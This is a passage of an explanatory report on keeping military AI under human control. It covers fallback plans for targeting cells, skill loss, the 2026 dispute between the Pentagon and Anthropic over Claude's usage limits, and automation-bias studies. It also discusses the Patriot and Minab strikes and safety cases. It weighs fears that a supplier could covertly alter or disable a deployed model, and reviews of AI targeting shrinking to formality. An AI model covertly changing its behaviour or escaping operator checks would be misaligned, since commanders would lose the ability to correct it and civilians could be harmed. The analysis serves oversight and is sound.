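Holding fire is the obvious safe state when a surveillance drone's AI is uncertain about a boat, but not when a missile is half a minute from a ship. The ship's backup might be an older fire-control mode that engages anything on a collision course above a certain speed, without using the AI's label. ASTM's design allows several recovery functions and requires a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. But to choose between holding fire and the older mode, the monitor must determine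 whether the ship is under attack, and it may have to rely on the same sensors whose data left the AI uncertain.

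## Working without the AI

A monitor can hand a drone over to a simple autopilot, but a headquarters that loses its AI has to fall back on its own people. It may lose the AI to a power cut, a cyberattack, a model that starts giving bad answers, or a break with the company that supplies it. The work continues only if the staff have the data, tools and recent practice to do it without the AI.

### Four methods in order

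US forces plan their communications as four ranked methods, called PACE: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The primary is the normal method, and the alternate does the job about as well. The contingency is slower or carries less. The emergency method is a last resort for the most important messages. A patrol might rank a satellite link first, then a long-range radio, a borrowed telephone line and finally a runner. The plan should name the event that triggers each move to the next method, so that both ends switch together. It should also avoid methods that depend on the same equipment.

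The ranking suits a cell of analysts who find and check targets. Suppose a cell has 12 analysts on duty at all times, which gives it 288 analyst-hours a day. A new target takes 1.5 analyst-hours with the usual AI model, 2 with a less familiar one and 8 by hand.

| Method | How the cell works | New targets a day | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The usual model proposes targets and analysts check them | 192 | First model, shared platform, network, databases |
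| Alternate | Another company's model does the same job | 144 | Second model, shared platform, network, databases |
| Contingency | Analysts search the records and images themselves and keep a spreadsheet | 36 | Databases, or a recent local copy |
| Emergency | Staff use paper maps, voice radio and a list approved before the failure | 0 | Radio and printed records |

If the shared platform fails, it takes the alternate down with it, and the cell has to go straight to the contingency.

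A named officer needs the authority to take the AI out of use. Bad answers are harder to notice than an outage because the model keeps running, so the plan should set a trigger for removing it, such as a number of errors found in a day's spot checks. A senior analyst then takes charge of the manual list. If the cell saves a local copy of its records every six hours, the data will be at most six hours old when manual work begins. That is recent enough for a bridge but not for a mobile missile launcher. The copy also preserves any errors in the original. Analysts working by hand from the outdated record behind the Minab school strike could have made the same mistake.

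Commanders have to accept the lower rate. If 150 requests a day keep arriving and the cell tries to handle them all by hand, each gets 1.9 hours instead of 8, and the analysts will probably skip checks to save time. The plan should therefore cap the number of targets and prioritize them by type.

The unfinished requests pile up. If *a* requests arrive each day, the cell handles *m* a day by hand and *c* a day with the AI, and the outage lasts *D* days, then clearing the backlog afterwards takes

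*D*(*a* − *m*) / (*c* − *a*) days.

A three-day outage leaves a backlog of 342 requests, which takes about eight days to clear. Many will be out of date by then, so the commander may do better to discard the old ones.

There are few real figures on how much staff can do without the AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. They say this was more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The New York Times account gave Claude a smaller role. The comparison with 2003 is a weak guide to what the same staff could do by hand, because the forces, weapons and targets were different too.

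Returning work to the AI needs as much care as taking it away. While the analysts worked by hand, they struck some targets, cleared others and corrected records. Somebody has to enter these changes, or the AI may propose a building that the analysts removed from the list the day before. Somebody also has to confirm that the original fault has gone. The cell can then run the AI beside the manual process for a shift, test it on some cases with known answers, and keep the manual list as the official one until the two agree or an officer has explained the differences.

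### A backup nobody has practised

The 8 hours in the example assume that analysts regularly do the job by hand. If they are out of practice and need 12, the cell handles 24 targets a day instead of 36, and nobody finds out until the AI has failed. Passwords for old databases also expire, printed maps go out of date, and units retire the software that people used before. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Retiring them probably saves money and training time, but each was also a possible backup.

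Managers can unintentionally speed up the loss of staff's ability to work without AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said staff may not bring in any product they have not run through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make them learn a new skill, which is reasonable. Staff could still write the first draft unaided, but the rule gives them no reason to do so.

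The best-known figures on lost skill come from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

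Lost skill is a plausible explanation, but the researchers compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also have contributed. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed as well.

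The result applies best to analysts who search images for rare objects while software draws boxes around likely ones, because their task is much like the doctors'. It is less relevant to planning, where an officer has to weigh supply, terrain and the enemy's intentions, and it doesn't show how skill changes over years. The military problem may be worse in one respect, because an analyst who misses a vehicle may never find out, whereas a laboratory examines the tissue that a doctor removes. The study is a good reason to expect some loss and to measure it, but the 6 points do not predict the size of the loss in a targeting cell.

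The US Navy dropped a manual skill and had to bring it back. The Naval Academy ended its requirement for celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, and the wider Navy stopped teaching it in 2006. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015, largely out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. A sextant needs no satellite or network, so it does not fail for the same reasons. It does need a clear sky, an accurate clock and a trained person, and it gives a position to within a mile or two, compared with a few metres for GPS, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. Navigators also need regular practice at sea, because a few hours in a classroom are not enough.

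A targeting cell could practise in a similar way by switching off the AI for a whole shift, sometimes without warning, and recording how many targets the analysts complete and how many they get wrong. The drill has to remove everything the analysts would lose in a real outage, including the AI's ranking from that morning, so that they can't keep relying on it.

The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A manual control helps only an operator who has kept the skill to use it. The Airbus crew near Perpignan got a message to trim by hand and did not do so.

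An official assessment of how AI affects essential military skills would need to give a unit the same test, without AI help, before and after it received the AI, and ideally compare it with a similar unit that had not received it. It would also need many cases. If a unit's detection rate fell from 28% to 22% between two drills of 100 images each, chance could easily explain the difference. The services should therefore pool results from many units, and start before the people who learned the job without AI have left it.

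### The break with Anthropic

A dispute between the supplier and the customer can also leave a cell without its AI, even when every computer is working. This happened to the Pentagon in 2026. Both sides' documents appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its limits on Claude's use and accept a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that the law had not kept up with the mass surveillance AI made possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied at a meeting in February that other vendors had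 never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Both allowed the military up to six months to change over. The war on Iran began the next day, with Claude in use.

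The government's main justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied wanting any part in operational decisions and described the two limits as high-level areas of use. Perhaps Anthropic meant the call to provide flexibility, but a commander planning for failures would also have to plan for the company not answering during a battle.

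The evidence in the case did not support the fear of a remote shutdown. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what users type. The government did not rebut this. Anthropic's usage limits existed only in the contract. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. That risk is real, because tests could miss a change whose effects appeared only rarely, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

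The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but left the department free to choose another vendor. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

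The slow removal of Claude is more useful to anyone planning a backup than the legal argument. A department memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days for the removal, until 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. In October the Korean news site iNews24, relaying the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using Claude about two months later than planned because so many systems contained it.

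These were favourable conditions. The military had months of notice, the deployed models kept running, and Amodei offered to go on supplying them at nominal cost, with engineers to help, for as long as the change took. A supplier that goes bankrupt or loses its data centre may give no notice. Some civilian agencies had almost no notice either. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and on 2 March the health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an organisation needs to do before it loses the supplier.

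Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Palantir sells the platform, which gives it an interest in saying this. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Neither man gave error rates from before and after the change, and users may well prefer a model that makes more mistakes.

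### The clause on suppliers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. No one may materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The "other means" matter more than the contract, because a contract lets the government sue a company that switches off a model but still leaves the cell without a model that day. Running the model on government-controlled computers, keeping a copy of the approved version and checking that its files have not changed would all work without the company's cooperation. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic already could not switch off Claude on the military's networks.

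None of this obliges a company to supply the next version. A stored model keeps working but gradually becomes outdated, much as a classifier does when the enemy changes its equipment. The clause also cannot stop the government from ending the relationship. The same memorandum directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to include companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, which may be the only time a unit that relies on such a company has to switch.

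### Eight suppliers, one platform

The department also responded by adding suppliers. On 1 May it raised the number of companies cleared to provide advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, by Kane and Chaudhry's count. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

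A second supplier protects against a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a fault in one company's model. It counts as an alternate in the PACE sense only if the second model is already installed, approved and tested on the cell's own tasks, and the cell has people who know how it tends to fail. Kane and Chaudhry found that the department had not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match the number of suppliers, so many of these second models may be untested.

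Adding AI suppliers does not protect against failures in the systems they share. Suppose each company's model is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the platform analysts use to reach the models is down 0.5% of the time. With one supplier, the analysts are without AI about 1.5% of the time, and with two, about 0.51%. With eight, the figure is still about 0.5%, because the platform causes almost every outage. Maven is such a platform for much of the US military and has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A wrong record in its databases reaches whichever model the analysts choose, and models from different companies also make many of the same errors even when the records are correct.

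Connections to other software can matter more than the choice of model. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to missing connections, since GenAI.mil users could not build agents or use the AI inside an email inbox. Adding another model to the portal would not supply those connections. A cell whose connections failed would lose the same speed even with all eight suppliers still under contract. It would again have to rely on its analysts, a recent copy of the records and whatever practice the analysts had had.

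## The human operator as the last check

Analysts who stay in practice can take over when the AI fails. They can also catch its mistakes while it is running, which is why armed forces usually keep a person between a model's output and a weapon. How many mistakes that person catches depends heavily on working conditions.

### What the operator needs

To be an effective check, the operator needs information that does not come from the AI, an understanding of where the AI tends to fail, the authority to refuse, and time. Richard and colleagues give a similar list and warn against treating human oversight as something a system either has or lacks.

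On the notional coast, a watch officer who sees only the classifier's label and the camera image can catch an obvious error, such as a buoy labelled as a boat. To identify a disguised attack craft, the officer needs another source of information, perhaps a radio call to the vessel or to the harbour it claims to have left. Knowing the classifier's limits helps the officer decide when to make that call. If the classifier performs badly when the sun is low, for example, contacts it flags at dusk need closer checking.

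Officers must have the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a superior, tired officers will tend to approve. Extra time does not make up for the lack of another source of information, because an officer without one can only look at the same picture for longer.

### Three levels of control

The strictest arrangement, often called having a human "in the loop", requires a person to approve an action before the system takes it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. A commander can also set limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and let the weapon select targets within them.

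Approval and veto differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the watch officer is busy on the radio for 30 seconds. If the system needs approval to fire, a real attacker gets 30 seconds closer. If the officer has only a veto, the system may fire on a fishing boat. A veto therefore suits defence against missiles better than it suits a patrol among civilian ships.

A commander who sets limits beforehand has hours to think and to find out where the fishing fleet will be, but has to judge before anyone knows which vessels will turn up. US policy calls for "appropriate" human judgement but doesn't prescribe one of these arrangements for every weapon.

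Decision-making can also shift from people to a system without anyone intending it. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that keeps reassigning tasks as units report in. Officers formally approve each change, but if they approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

### The time budget

Suppose 1,000 contacts arrive in an hour and the classifier defers 5% of them to one operator, who needs 90 seconds for each. Those 50 cases take 75 minutes, so ten are left over after the first hour. If contacts keep arriving at that rate, 40 cases are waiting after four hours, and a new one will wait an hour for its turn.

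The operator could keep up by spending 72 seconds on each case instead of 90, but saving those 18 seconds may mean skipping the radio call.

With two operators sharing the cases, each is busy 62.5% of the time. They need the slack because cases arrive in bunches. If cases arrive at random, each takes a fixed time *s*, and the operator is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

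*W* = *us* / [2(1 − *u*)].

A case waits 75 seconds on average when the operator is busy 62.5% of the time, nearly seven minutes at 90%, and more than 14 minutes at 95%. A roster that keeps operators busy almost all the time may look efficient, but its checks can come too late to be useful against a fast boat.

Fog might raise the share of deferred contacts from 5% to 20%, which would create five hours of work every hour. The deferral rule therefore has to suit the number of people on duty. In the planning system that Richard and colleagues describe, the number of items each officer monitors depends on how fast the system produces them, regardless of how many the staff can handle. They also cite research on remote supervision in which available time was one of the best predictors of how well people took over, often better than experience.

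### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. They hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

The British inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The inquiry judged the classification criteria, which covered such missiles from all over the world, much too broad for the threat from Iraq. Electronic identification might have corrected the mistake, but the Tornado's equipment for answering coded queries had probably lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification method.

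The crew were allowed to hold fire, but they had only about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace picture. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

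A US Defense Science Board task force reported similar problems in 2005. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. When aircraft so greatly outnumber missiles, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have made about four such errors while engaging nine real missiles.

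The F/A-18 case shows how people can misjudge how much control they have. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an officer who saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer did not order them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched once they were ready. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the 2003 losses to a combination of human and machine failures, with a habit of defaulting to the automatic settings contributing.

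### Petrov's false alarm, and a warning against copying him

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command post that received satellite warnings. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the warnings.

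Petrov drew on knowledge that was not in the satellite data. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and had faults. Staff watching the satellite's visual images could not see a launch, and ground radar had not confirmed one, though the missiles would not yet have been in range. He also had several minutes to assess the warning, compared with one minute for the Patriot crew. His job was only to report the warning, so others would still have had to decide whether to launch.

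Petrov's judgement was good but uncertain, and he later described it as a 50–50 guess. An attack on Soviet leaders could have begun with only a few missiles, and in that case the same reasoning would have misled an officer.

In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it deserves more trust than one's own judgement. In its account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry had given a slightly different account, in which the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it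 was descending and sending a military one. In both accounts, the ship's equipment had correct information that the crew did not act on.

Training people to distrust AI in general would therefore be a poor remedy for the Patriot losses. Operators need to know which outputs to doubt, as Petrov did, at least for the system he was using.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a wrong instruction because the machine gave it. Both errors become more likely when the machine is usually right. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulator while an automatic system watched the engines for faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught 82%. Improving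 a model may therefore make its remaining errors harder for operators to catch.

Experience only partly helps people catch an AI system's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

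In the largest study with a military task, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the stated competence of the adviser also affected the results. If military operators show the same pattern, a one-day introduction to AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it than no training would.

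Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The later study by Kahn and colleagues casts some doubt on this. In May 2025 they gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

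That is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The public had answered by mid-2023 and the cadets answered in 2025, and in between chatbots became familiar to almost everyone. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to reproduce the boredom of a long watch, and the cadets were not under fire.

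Experiments have found that errors in a language model's advice can greatly reduce professionals' accuracy. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice.

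In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, business consultants worked on a problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to using it.

Neither experiment involved soldiers, and both models are now old. A newer model would make fewer errors, but the 1993 result suggests that people would check it less. Fluent explanations may not help. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance because they made answers seem more plausible, whether right or wrong.

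### The speed of the Iran campaign

Central Command generated roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Pentagon data cited by Kane and Chaudhry. They also cite a book on Project Maven that reports the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day, or one every 17 seconds.

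Kahn and colleagues write that the Maven Smart System got information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that used to take hours or days. Claude was one component of Maven (Defense One, 2026), so its role is easy to confuse with that of the whole system.

Maven's image recognition has made many mistakes for human analysts to correct. Air Force Times cites figures published in 2024 that put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also measure object recognition, which was not the main problem at the school in Minab, where the records were out of date.

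### What is known about Minab

More than 120 days after the strike on the school, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). By March, the military's own inquiry had preliminarily found the US responsible, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Death counts still differ, with a UN mission reporting 157 and Iranian state media reporting 168 children and 14 adults.

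Several news organisations report, mostly citing unnamed officials, that old data led to the strike. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated records supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times findings summarised by Futurism. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays Los Angeles Times reporting that people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

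Accounts differ more on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

AI's part in the Minab strike is still unproven. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security reports that investigators considered whether an AI system was a cause, though officials called this unlikely. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether or how the company's software helped select targets in Iran. David Petraeus, a retired general,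 said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry at that time.

These statements can all be true. People could have left an old record in the database that listed the building as military, Maven could have recommended the building because of that record, and a person could then have approved the recommendation without catching the error. Without the inquiry's findings, this is a guess.

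Senior commanders decided to ignore the alerts about old intelligence, according to unnamed sources cited by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Before a strike based on old target data, intelligence officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Völkerrechtsblog points out that the agency itself uses Maven, so this second check may use some of the same software as the first. US doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

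Cohen also reports that as of early July commanders had not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review after the strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. But Central Command had restricted access to the interviews from that inquiry, so officers still planning strikes could not learn from them.

### Does review become a formality?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The figures from Iran seem to support them, since nobody can investigate a building in 86 seconds.

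However, the rate alone does not prove that the reviews were empty, because many people can review targets at once. If a thorough review takes two hours of staff time, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours, or 167 people working one 12-hour shift each. A large headquarters could probably find that many. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war, and The Decoder reports that Central Command did review targets beforehand.

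The small staffs that Maven's supporters advertise make this defence harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues repeat a claim that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 war. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts handled 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes of staff time for each. Some of the 2,000 did clerical work that software can do, but others were in effect extra reviewers, and a smaller cell loses them. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, or how many proposals they rejected.

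Officials also reply that a person always makes the final decision. Those quoted by the New York Times said that the school strike would be "human error" whatever the inquiry found about AI. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it does not show that the person had the means to catch the mistake. At Minab, warnings reportedly existed and the commanders had the authority to stop, but they were short of time, partly because they had chosen to move so fast.

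A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected militants in Gaza as targets. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the most important human decision was choosing that threshold, and an officer reviewing one name could do little about it.

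Lawfare argues that the Pentagon's practices are the problem, whether or not AI was involved, and cites a mistaken US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians. People make such errors without AI, but AI can raise the number of strikes, as Semafor notes. If a new system halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but tripled the total number of strikes, the number of wrong strikes would rise by 50%.

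Evidence is lacking that AI has made targeting more accurate overall. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced. AI may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. Still, the findings from Somalia, one of the first places where the US military tried AI, do not support the claim that it reduces harm.

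The critics' case is strong for the first days of a campaign, when there are the most targets and commanders are most rushed. It is weaker for slower operations. The Pentagon could answer much of it by publishing the staff hours per target and the share of proposals that reviewers rejected.

### Measures that researchers have tested

Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first on 199 participants, who received AI advice about the nutrients in meals. On average, participants who had to think first followed wrong advice less often than those who received an explanation with it, but they liked these designs less. People who enjoy demanding thinking got most of the benefit.

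Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer can make them reject good advice as well as bad. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, and some recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first is therefore most useful where acting on a wrong answer is much worse than a delay, as with an attack on a building.

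On the notional coast, having officers look at each contact before they see the classifier's answer would not be enough. If they review only flagged contacts, they already know the answer. Mixing in some unflagged contacts would hide it and might also reveal a few of the hostile vessels that the classifier missed, but it would give the officers more work.

Testers can plant errors to see whether reviewers are paying attention. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations and why, but a high approval rate can mean that the system is good or that approval has become routine. Testers can tell which only if they know how often the system is wrong. The coastal classifier raises 194 flags a month, and 99 of them are false. Officers who approved 90% of the flags would reject only 19, so they would approve at least 80 false ones.

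In a targeting cell, nobody knows the true error rate, so supervisors could test reviewers by inserting cases with known faults, such as a building that has since become a clinic. Airport security similarly uses software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The cell's software would have to remove each planted case as soon as the reviewer had decided, so that it never reached a weapon. Supervisors should also pool the results, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

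Planted cases may also improve vigilance, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In an experiment with simulated baggage, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets, and feedback on the answers, reduced the misses.

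Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested workload limits directly by having 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles to manage. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16. The researchers suggested that people begin to do markedly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time.

At that limit, an operator who needs 90 seconds for each case can take 28 an hour, so the 50 deferred contacts need two operators. If only two are on duty, the commander has to decide what happens to the 57th contact in an hour. It can wait on a quiet coast, but in a bombing campaign the people proposing targets can always produce more, so a limit works only if the cell stops accepting new targets when its reviewers reach it.

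## Recording the evidence for relying on a system

Tests with planted errors, injected faults and unseen images each measure one part of a system. A commander deciding whether to use the coastal classifier needs to know what the results mean for the system as a whole, and whether they still apply to the version on the patrol boat. An assurance case sets this out in a documented argument linking claims about the system to the evidence for them. When the claims are about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

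British industry has used safety cases for decades. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the British regulator's guide for operators of military aircraft, traces them to a 1974 law that set goals for employers instead of prescribing a fix for each known hazard. Regulations made them compulsory for offshore installations in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) recommends assurance case arguments.

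### Claims, evidence and argument

The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work the British manual draws on, says engineers often neglect the argument, collecting test reports but leaving readers to work out how these relate to the requirements.

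Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 daytime images correctly and the navy claims that it works at night. However good the evidence is, someone still has to argue that daytime results apply at night, and for an ordinary camera they would not. Richard and colleagues consider this kind of argument the weakest part of the case for AI agents too, because an agent in service may differ from the one that testers examined.

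A full safety case includes every test report and design document, which may run to thousands of pages. Kelly distinguishes it from the safety case report, a short document that summarises the argument as it stands at a given time and refers to the evidence. Most commanders will read only the report.

### A short case for the coastal classifier

An invented case for the classifier might begin with the top claim that the classifier is good enough for a watch officer on this coast to use in deciding which contacts to examine first. The claim covers 20 listed types of vessel, at ranges up to 15 kilometres and in visibility of at least 5 kilometres. It does not cover decisions to attack. Four subclaims support it.

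| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier finds at least 90% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags at most 1.5% of others | On images the developers never saw, it found 380 of 400 hostile vessels and wrongly flagged 200 of 20,000 others | When the sun was low, it found only 34 of 40 |
| It usually defers when it meets an unfamiliar type of vessel | It deferred on 54 of 60 approaches by three types of boat left out of its training | The next new type may resemble none of the three |
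| If it fails, the crew can return to radar and binoculars within a minute | Testers injected 30 faults, and the crew took over in time after every one | Nobody has tested a failure of the power supply that the camera and radar share |
| Officers reject most wrong flags | Ordinary crews rejected 84 of 100 planted wrong flags | Shifts in the trial lasted two hours, and real ones last six |

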